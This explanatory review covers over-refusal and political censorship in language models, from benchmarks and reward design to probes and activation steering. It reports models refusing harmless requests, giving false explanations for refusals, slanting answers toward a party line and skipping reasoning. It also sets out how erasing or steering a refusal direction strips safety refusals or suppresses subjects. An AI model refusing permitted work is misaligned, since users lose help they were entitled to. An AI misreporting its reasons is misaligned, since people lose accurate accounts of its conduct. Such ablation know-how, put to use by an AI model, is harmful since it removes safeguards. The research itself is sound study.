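Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the wording of these examples. The examples don't mark which words make a request harmful, so the model learns to associate refusal with wording that merely happens to occur in harmful requests, as well as with wording that signals harm. The paper calls both kinds of cue refusal triggers. The model later refuses harmless requests that contain the incidental wording.

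*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Strengthening safety training so that a model refuses more of the harmful requests may also make it refuse far more questions like this one.

A model that refuses a harmless request could often have answered it. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses, its candidates for the next token still include words that don't belong to a refusal, but it doesn't choose them. The paper's method adjusts the probabilities while the model writes, without retraining it. On five test sets, this lowered refusals of harmless requests by an average of 10.35%, while refusals of malicious requests rose by 0.13%.

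Even an accurate rule refuses many more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a rule blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, the rule refuses 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of its refusals are mistakes. For the rule to refuse as many harmful requests as harmless ones, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to about 0.1%.

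The rule still does more good than harm if answering one harmful request causes more damage than refusing 20 harmless ones. That is plausible for instructions on making a virus more dangerous, but much less so for a rude poem about a president.

### Measuring over-refusal

Testers can measure over-refusal with pairs of requests that share words but differ in purpose. For example, a tester might pair "How do I kill a Python process?" with "How do I kill my neighbour's python?" A good model answers the first and refuses the second. The test needs both kinds of request because a model could get a perfect score on the harmless ones by answering everything, or on the harmful ones by refusing everything. On a test with equal numbers of each, the rule in the example above would be right 98.5% of the time, even though most of its refusals in ordinary use would be mistakes.

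XSTest (2023), a test suite for "exaggerated safety behaviours", and OR-Bench (2024) are early benchmarks of over-refusal, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) still cites both. Newer studies often use a language model to mark the responses. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as the judge, tells it that each request sounds harmful but is benign, and asks only whether the response was an unwarranted denial. The researchers therefore decide beforehand which requests are harmless. The Python question is clearly harmless, but people disagree about whether some requests for satire and political argument are.

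Over-refusal remains common in some kinds of model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken input and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. A model's refusal rate could change noticeably with the system prompt. A prompt calling for more scrutiny raised refusals in some models, but in others it had little effect or lowered them for certain subjects.

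Some leading chatbot models do much better, at least in their developers' own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still handled harmful requests well, which suggests that developers can reduce over-refusal without making a model lax about harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

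### Helping in part

Before OpenAI changed what it rewards in training, it trained models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). This made the outcome depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed specifications when a question about igniting a firework compound read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

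For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the answer instead of the request. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a serious breach of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance. Another, *h*, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful the answer is, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

If a full answer to a risky chemistry question is perfectly helpful but breaches the policy, *h* is 1, *s* is 0 and the reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so its reward might be 0.1. A general explanation that omits the dangerous quantities might get 0.6, so training favours it over both. Helpfulness also includes offering safe alternatives, so training rewards the model for doing more than apologising when it has to refuse.

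Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method made answers safer when the requested information had both innocent and dangerous uses, and left them about as safe otherwise. It also made them substantially more helpful. OpenAI graded its own models, but because the comparison was controlled, the new reward probably caused the difference.

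*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. This helps users, but it makes suppression harder to measure. Partial answers deliberately leave something out, and a tester who counts only refusals will record an improvement even if the omitted part was harmless. If a developer applied the same method to politics, a model could answer every question about a protest without saying why people were protesting.

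### When a separate filter does the blocking

A service can block harmless requests even if its model would answer them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests.

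Anthropic accepted many such mistakes in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks, in which a query goes to another model, fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

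Anthropic achieved this drop by retraining the filter, so the drop isn't evidence that Fable 5's own willingness to discuss biology changed. Claude Mythos 5 allows a more direct comparison because it is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. If the two services respond differently to the same cybersecurity question, the safeguards are the likely cause. But most outsiders can't make this comparison, because Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected users.

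The filter also complicates ordinary testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one general test by the company Artificial Analysis, which included Opus 4.8's answers in the score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Testers also have to check any files and web search results in the conversation, because the classifiers examine these as well as the user's message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A harmless question can therefore fail because of an attachment.

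Anthropic initially handled one subject less openly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's launch documents on measures that limited Claude's effectiveness in developing advanced language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Anthropic's estimate that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic and its later announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The limits were publicly disclosed, but before that change no refusal would have alerted a user to them, so the user could easily have mistaken a weaker answer for the best the model could produce.

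A system prompt can produce over-refusal too. SpeechMap, an open project that tests how models respond to requests for controversial writing, found that xAI's grok-4-fast fully answered only about 78% of the requests. xAI then changed the system prompt and asked for another test. The score rose to 94.1% with the model's reasoning turned on and to 97.9% with it off. Much of the reluctance therefore depended on the prompt, although training must have made the model responsive to such instructions.

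### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how unevenly models can refuse political requests. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, sent identical requests about ten countries to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five countries, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

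For each country, the researchers chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. They used seven requests: two for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for a justification of violence or a satirical depiction of it. With five repetitions, this made 14,000 queries, of which 13,524 produced a response. Software sorted the responses into refusals and fulfilled requests, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample. A flyer that praised its target also counted as a refusal.

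The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The margin of error runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

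The average hides large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks in eight of them:

| Model | Freer countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

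A separate table on Taiwan in the same report contradicts the text by listing some refusals by Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but about equally for both groups, so its refusals seem to reflect a general tendency to avoid writing political attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more of the requests about restrictive countries than either DeepSeek model did, although China's rules on political content apply to DeepSeek.

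Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and produced all five against Donald Trump. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which was false, given its flyers about other leaders. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when refusing a request from Australia. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused.

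Taiwan protects political speech, so speech laws can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four free countries. The model may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because so much writing about it concerns the dispute with China. If so, it was applying caution learned from that writing to harmless requests, much as other models refuse harmless requests that contain the word "kill".

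Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups, and over 90% of requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. In the restrictive group, 57% of the answers against protesting mentioned "risk", compared with 12% in the freer group. Advice not to protest may therefore reflect concern for the user's safety more than approval of the government.

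The same concern could explain some of the refused flyers. The request said the protest was in the country concerned, where handing out such a flyer might lead to arrest. The Board suggests that demonstrators in Brisbane, Australia, might get less help with a protest about China or Saudi Arabia, but it didn't test that situation, because only the computer's address was in Australia. Repeating the request with the protest explicitly in Brisbane would show how many refusals depend on danger to the protesters.

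The researchers used the models through Google's and Microsoft's programming interfaces, with the optional content filters switched off. This suggests that most refusals came from the models themselves, but the results don't show what users of the companies' own apps would see. All the requests were in English, and the two kinds tested can't represent political criticism in general. The Board gets its money from a trust that Meta funded, but Meta had no role in the research, and its model showed one of the wider gaps. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that Meta declined to comment on the findings to Fortune and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

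### Facts and arguments

Models refuse far less when a user asks only for political facts. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The models refused in 3.3% of 156,486 responses. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries.

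Gemini gave fewer refusals in a separate run with nearly all its filters off, but the study lists different versions of Gemini for the two runs, so the filters may not account for the whole difference. Some of the refusals were also doubtful. The judging model marked one response as a refusal when the response explained that there were two prominent men named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

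Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek only to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

SpeechMap asks models for arguments, and they refuse much more often. It graded about 64% of 569,000 responses from 269 models as complete, 28% as denials and 7% as evasive. Mistral's models and most of xAI's rank near the top, while Anthropic's score of 39.3 placed it 20th among developers. A model's score can also vary greatly by mode. Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning and 62.6% without it.

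The scores also depend on the judge. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with a Grok model to save money, about 5% of individual grades changed. The average across all models barely moved, but Anthropic's score fell by 3.6 points. The new judge comes from xAI, one of the developers SpeechMap ranks. Since SpeechMap publishes its data, others can repeat the grading with a different judge.

Rankings of developers vary even more with the choice of test. An earlier SpeechMap leaderboard put OpenAI 16th out of 19, while a 2025 study by The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, placed OpenAI's GPT-5 second for openness to contested subjects. The study used more than 500 prompts and also examined the companies' terms of service. SpeechMap includes some requests for writing that many people would find offensive, so a low score does not mean that every refusal was a mistake, and a score of 100%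 is not SpeechMap's goal.

### Accident or policy?

Some people would call any of these refusals censorship if it suppresses lawful speech. The Oversight Board uses the phrase "censorship-by-proxy" for restrictions that spread beyond the countries that impose them, whether intentionally or not. The Board relies on United Nations principles under which companies should address harm they are involved in, even if they did not intend it. Another argument is practical. If the definition required intent, any company could avoid the charge of censorship by keeping its training secret.

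Calling something censorship usually implies that someone meant to suppress it. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Board's findings with the US Federal Trade Commission's concern that companies might "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. If suppression counted as censorship regardless of intent, a model that refused to explain how to stop a Python process would be censoring computer science. Intent also affects the remedy, because a developer can correct an accident with better training examples, but deliberate suppression will return in the next model unless someone changes the policy behind it.

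Fable 5's biology filter shows that intent has degrees. Anthropic meant to block biology questions and knew that most users who asked them were harmless, but its stated aim was to keep people from making weapons, and it told users when the filter acted. Users lose something when harmless questions are blocked, and the developer should fix that whatever its intent. An accusation of censorship also requires evidence that someone wanted to keep the information or viewpoint itself from users.

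Auditors can look for such evidence by varying the request. If a model refuses because of an alarming word, removing the word should end the refusal. If it refuses the same subject in every wording, the wording alone isn't the cause. The auditor can then request the opposite content, such as a flyer praising Xi Jinping instead of one attacking him. General caution about political material should affect both flyers, whereas a policy of protecting him would block only the attack. The Board never asked for a flyer praising a leader, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. A plausible safety excuse doesn't prove the refusal is accidental either, since the researchers who planted over-refusal with altered examples taught their models to give such excuses.

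Changes over time offer another clue. Dai and colleagues repeated their test every two weeks and saw GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rise substantially in August 2025, with no announcement from OpenAI. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing it. A sudden change on one subject suggests that someone altered the model or its safeguards, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether they did so because of the news. A developer's response to the problem is also evidence. xAI changed its prompt when SpeechMap reported the refusals, which suggests that it had not wanted them.

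The most direct evidence is in records that only the developer holds, such as instructions to raters, refusal examples and requests from governments. The Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests throughout a model's development. An instruction not to criticise a particular leader would show that the suppression was a policy. If the records instead contained many examples of refusing to write threats against public figures, but none of writing harmless satire about them, the suppression would more likely be accidental.

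## Evidence from inside open-weight models

Outsiders rarely see a developer's instructions to raters or its refusal examples. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, meaning they can record and change what the model computes before it answers. When a model evades a question, this access can help show whether it represents the subject as sensitive internally, and what then makes it evade a question it might otherwise have answered.

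### Activations, directions and probes

A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, which add to or subtract from the numbers. These numbers are the model's activations, and each list in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 of them. Researchers usually record the list for the last token of the prompt, because the model uses it to compute the start of its answer.

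Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Prompts with something in common tend to produce activations in the same part of this space. To find a direction for political sensitivity, a researcher can average the activations for sensitive prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is an arrow pointing from the harmless average to the sensitive one.

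Probes, the classifiers that Slocum and colleagues used on planted claims, can also detect political sensitivity. The probe multiplies each number in the list by a coefficient, adds up the results, and labels the prompt "sensitive" if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers train it by finding coefficients that reproduce the correct labels on a set of examples. They build probes for many other concepts the same way, including some meant to detect lies.

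An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change, as Anthropic did when it turned up the bridge feature in Golden Gate Claude.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusals in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful instructions and those for 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the direction that worked best on separate examples.

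When the researchers erased this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers could also make the erasure permanent by editing the weights so that no layer could write along the direction, which cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

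Arditi and colleagues caution that they don't know what the direction means; it controls refusal, but it might represent "harm" or "danger". This matters for political censorship because a question about a massacre, for example, doesn't ask for help committing one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed in two small models that one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests. But even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general, such as when a prompt told the model to turn down every request. A direction computed from harmful requests may therefore miss refusals that have another cause, so researchers have to test it on political questions.

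### Why a perfect probe may show nothing

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank trained probes on nine open-weight models to recognise subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Frank wrote 24 prompts on six such subjects, including Tiananmen and Tibet, and paired each with a similar prompt on another subject. The probes labelled all 48 prompts correctly at every layer tested.

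This perfect score does not show that the models mark political subjects for special treatment, because Frank got the same score in Qwen3-8B with probes that separated food from technology and geography from music. When Frank shuffled the political labels at random, the probes still reproduced all of them from the third layer onward.

Frank had only 48 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, so a perfect score on them was almost certain before the experiment began. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line, but it can't always do this with four. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can divide up to 4,097 points into any two groups, barring unlucky arrangements.

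Testing the probe on a subject missing from its training examples avoids this problem. Suppose a probe trained on prompts about Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Xi Jinping and COVID correctly labels prompts about Tiananmen. It can't have memorised the Tiananmen labels, so the activations must have something in common across the subjects. When each subject was left out in turn, the probes' average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. In a related test that held out a mixture of prompts instead of a whole subject, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

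These figures are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), the best layer scored 94.8%, but the average over a range of layers fixed in advance was 78.8%. Some held-out subjects also had only two prompts. Still, the gap between real and shuffled labels is evidence that the models represent political sensitivity as a general concept.

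A model needs some idea of which subjects are politically sensitive to discuss politics competently, so having that concept is not a sign of censorship. The probe scored 99% on Phi-4-mini, a model from Microsoft. Probes also worked on Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that refused none of the political prompts in English.

A probe may also detect something in the prompt that has little to do with the behaviour under study. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) includes a control for this, though it studies a different behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B was given 100 mildly awkward requests, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question. A probe predicted which it would do, before it wrote anything, with 87% accuracy on held-out examples. But a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had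 not written any of the responses, made the same prediction with 72% accuracy. Much of the signal therefore came from the ambiguity of the requests, which any competent model would detect.

An auditor can use the same control for censorship by training a second probe on a model that answers political questions freely. If the second probe is as accurate as the one trained on the suspect model, both are probably detecting the subject of the question, and neither is evidence of a trained tendency to evade that subject.

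### Removing a direction

If a direction helps to cause censorship, removing it should change the answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* uses this formula:

h′ = h − α(h·v̂)v̂

Here *h* is the model's activation at some layer, and v̂ is the direction, scaled to length one. The product h·v̂ measures how far the activation extends along the direction, α sets the strength of the change, and h′ is the altered activation, which the model uses from then on. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), then h·v̂ is 3. Setting α = 1 removes the part of *h* along v̂ and leaves the rest unchanged, so h′ is (0, 4).

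Frank used strengths from 2 to 20 in Qwen3-8B. The example becomes (−3, 4) with α = 2 and (−21, 4) with α = 8. At these strengths, the formula pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of only removing the component, which is more likely to damage the model's other abilities. At 20, the answers began to lose coherence.

Frank applied the method to four models and concludes that three gave accurate answers after the political direction was removed. However, human reviewers rated only 17 of the three models' 32 answers as accurate after the change, up from 15 before. Partly accurate answers rose from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Two of the three models, Phi-4-mini and GLM-4-9B, had little censorship to remove. The result is better evidence that the method did not harm these models than that it uncovered hidden facts.

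The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the party. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date and 1% were accurate. Frank's figure of 72% for invented answers also includes vague text that was no longer about the subject.

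Frank argues that in Qwen3-8B the direction carries both facts about the events and their sensitivity, so removing it removes both. In support of this, removing the direction for harmful requests instead caused no such substitutions, although 58% of the answers were still refusals or evasions. The high intervention strengths may also have damaged the model and caused some of the inventions. In either case, an auditor can't conclude from a false answer after such a change that the model never learned the truth.

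As a control, Frank removed sentiment, formality and random directions. None of these consistently reduced political refusals, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. But the effect of removing the political direction depended on the prompts used to compute it. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone ended nearly all refusals on that subject, while removing one computed from prompts on eight subjects lowered the refusal rate by only about four or five percentage points.

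The Tiananmen test was flawed because Frank had chosen the strength partly on the same prompts used to measure the effect. Frank repeated it with separate prompts, but the unaltered model refused none of the ten new test prompts, so there were no refusals to remove.

### Political refusals and safety refusals

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that political refusals can be removed without removing other refusals. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied an 80-billion-weight Qwen model that refused 92% of 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. They computed a direction from about 1,500 political prompts and 3,700 others, including mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation, then shifted the activations slightly in the opposite direction at 16 layers.

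Refusals fell to 24%, while the model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. The language model that judged the answers also counted deflections and state-aligned accounts as refusals, so replacing refusals with propaganda would not have lowered the figure. The researchers had not aimed for zero, because some of the questions called for insurrection or other seriously illegal acts.

Two models with 4 billion weights also refused far fewer harmful requests. In one of them, refusals of political questions fell from 89% to 33%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, while a large model represents different kinds separately. They tested only one large model, so something other than size may explain the difference.

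Frank compared the two kinds of refusal by measuring the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In four of five models, the cosine was close to 0. In GLM-4-9B, it reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 at the same layer with another, so the overlap depended on how Frank defined the political direction. Small samples can also give misleading results. For Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

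When a model's directions for political censorship and for refusing harmful requests are perpendicular, a developer may be able to remove the censorship without making the model help with weapons or fraud. But each model needs its own direction. Qwen3-8B's political direction had almost nothing in common with GLM-4-9B's, and when Frank removed Qwen3-8B's direction from GLM-4-9B, refusals only fell from five of 48 prompts to four.

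The results also depend on the method. On the 80-billion-weight model, other formulas and training sets left refusal rates of 27% to 67%. A failed attempt to remove censorship is therefore weak evidence that no direction controls it. Casademunt and colleagues also tried removing the refusal direction from censored Chinese models and steering them towards honesty.

García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were true, which is a serious gap given what Qwen3-8B did. They also pushed the model toward refusing, which raised refusals of questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on other prompts. When they tried to reach 100%, the model refused almost everything. Anyone who runs a model can therefore use such a direction to suppress a subject, at least partly, without retraining the model.

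### Detecting, routing and answering

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes censorship as a sequence in which the model detects that a subject is sensitive, routes it to a learned policy, and answers according to that policy. The policy may be to refuse, give the official account, change the subject or answer normally. According to the paper, post-training mainly teaches the routing and leaves the model's knowledge in place.

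The best evidence for treating detection and routing as separate is that models with similar probe results behave very differently. For each of four models, human reviewers read 32 answers to politically sensitive prompts in Chinese. They found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They judged 88% of GLM-4-9B's answers accurate, and Phi-4-mini gave mostly evasive answers. A model's behavior can also vary by language. GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from Zhipu, gave accurate, detailed answers to all 32 English prompts but refused three of 16 in Chinese.

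Frank calls the sequence a descriptive framework and acknowledges that a different internal design could produce the same results. Frank inferred routing from cases in which the answers changed while the model still detected the subject, and did not observe it directly in this study.

If the policy can be something other than refusal, a developer can change how a model censors without making it more open. Frank looked for such a change in the Qwen family, using 16 provocative prompts in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the slant of each answer that wasn't a refusal, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party line).

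| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank's summary is that refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while slant rose to its maximum. But refusals had first risen from 6% to 25%, and slant was already high in the oldest model. All the Qwen models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University, so the judge did not give every political answer a high score.

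Sixteen prompts is a very small sample. In a wider test of 46 models, Frank compared how often each model censored Chinese subjects and matching Western ones. The gap for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 fell from 88 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind to 9 with 32. The judge, Gemini, also tended to label answers as political when people did not. In another set of 96 answers, it classified 43 as evasive in the party's favour, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14. The exact slant scores are therefore unreliable, but the newest Qwen models clearly answered these questions and followed the party line.

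Instead of refusing a request or giving a slanted answer, a model can deflect. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by referring the user to official channels, but only 2% in English.

### The components that do the routing

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of a model that turn detection into refusal, concentrating on attention heads. These are small components within each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

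To test an attention head, Frank ran the model on a sensitive prompt and replaced the head's activation with its activation from a matching harmless prompt. If the head matters, the model should behave slightly more as it does on the harmless prompt. Frank also did the reverse, inserting the activation from the sensitive prompt into the harmless run. Of ten promising heads in Qwen3-8B, one in layer 17 had the strongest combined effect across 120 pairs of prompts. This head attends mainly to the sensitive word in the question.

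Frank calls this head a "gate" and several later heads "amplifiers", because these strengthen a signal that favours refusal. When Frank disabled the gate, the contributions of five of six later heads shrank. Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B had a similar arrangement in different places. But the gate's own effect was tiny, as swapping its activation closed only about 1% of the gap between the sensitive and harmless prompts on Frank's internal measure.

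The gate therefore does not control censorship by itself. Frank tested how disabling parts of Phi-4-mini changed its actual answers to 33 harmful requests, using human reviewers who did not know which version had written each answer. The unaltered model refused all 33, the version with the gate disabled refused 32, and the version with ten heads disabled across several layers refused eight. Frank did not repeat this test on Qwen's political refusals. If those refusals work similarly, an auditor won't find censorship by inspecting one component, and a developer won't remove it by disabling one.

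### Skipped reasoning

In models that reason before they answer, censorship can also act during the reasoning. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied three small models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They gave the models 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

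On sensitive prompts, the models often opened their reasoning section and closed it without writing anything, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression". The smallest model did this 60% of the time and the other two about 75%, compared with about 5% or less for harmful prompts and 3% or less for harmless ones. Nearly all the political refusals came without reasoning. Another 33% to 44% of all responses to sensitive prompts skipped the reasoning but did not refuse, and these often followed the government's position.

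Qiu and colleagues found facts in R1's reasoning that were missing from its answers. Auditors can't make that comparison when a model writes no reasoning, but an empty reasoning section is a useful warning sign because they can count such sections automatically, without judging whether an answer is slanted. An empty section doesn't prove censorship in any one case, since the models occasionally skipped their reasoning on harmless prompts too.

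The model's habit of skipping its reasoning is also easy to measure internally. Right after the marker that opens the reasoning section, one token leads to an empty section and another to ordinary reasoning. The difference between their probabilities gives each prompt a score from −1 to 1. Cyberey and Evans used these scores to compute a direction for skipping the reasoning, then shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction. The model reasoned more often and gave information it had withheld, including reasons Tiananmen is taboo in China.

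The model's answer about Taiwan changed with the strength of the steering. At first it repeated that there is only one China. With moderate steering it described the question as complex, and with strong steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. These can't all be the model's real view, and the method doesn't show which of them, if any, the model would have written without the censorship. Steering is better at recovering facts that an auditor can check elsewhere than at revealing a model's "true" opinion on a disputed question.

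### Comparing two models feature by feature

The methods described so far require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Frank had to choose political prompts before computing a political direction, so the method would have missed censorship of a subject nobody thought to test. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead searched for anything that one model represents and another does not.

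Their tool, a crosscoder, learns a dictionary of features like the bridge feature in Claude. It approximates an activation as the sum of a small number of features, much as a recipe lists a few ingredients out of the thousands in a shop. The two models share one dictionary, but each feature has a separate direction in each model. If a feature matters in only one of them, its direction there should be long and its direction in the other model short. The relative norm measures this:

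R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

Here ‖d_A‖ and ‖d_B‖ are the lengths of the feature's directions in models A and B. If the lengths are 9 and 1, R is 0.9, and the feature belongs mostly to model A. An R of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and an R near 0 means it belongs to model B.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss differences between models because its training favors features that help reconstruct both. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and left the rest shared. A feature in Llama's part has a length of exactly zero in Qwen, so its R is 1 by design. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chatbot conversations.

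Qwen's part of the dictionary contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's part included a feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely superior. The ordinary crosscoder produced only one broad Communist Party feature. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, revealed another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model and one for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS.

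A feature's label is only a guess about what it does, so the researchers tested the features by amplifying and suppressing them. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave propaganda when they amplified the Communist Party feature and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Amplifying the American feature turned Llama's balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when they amplified its copyright feature. Suppressing that feature ended the refusals, but the model mostly made up the text it was asked to reproduce.

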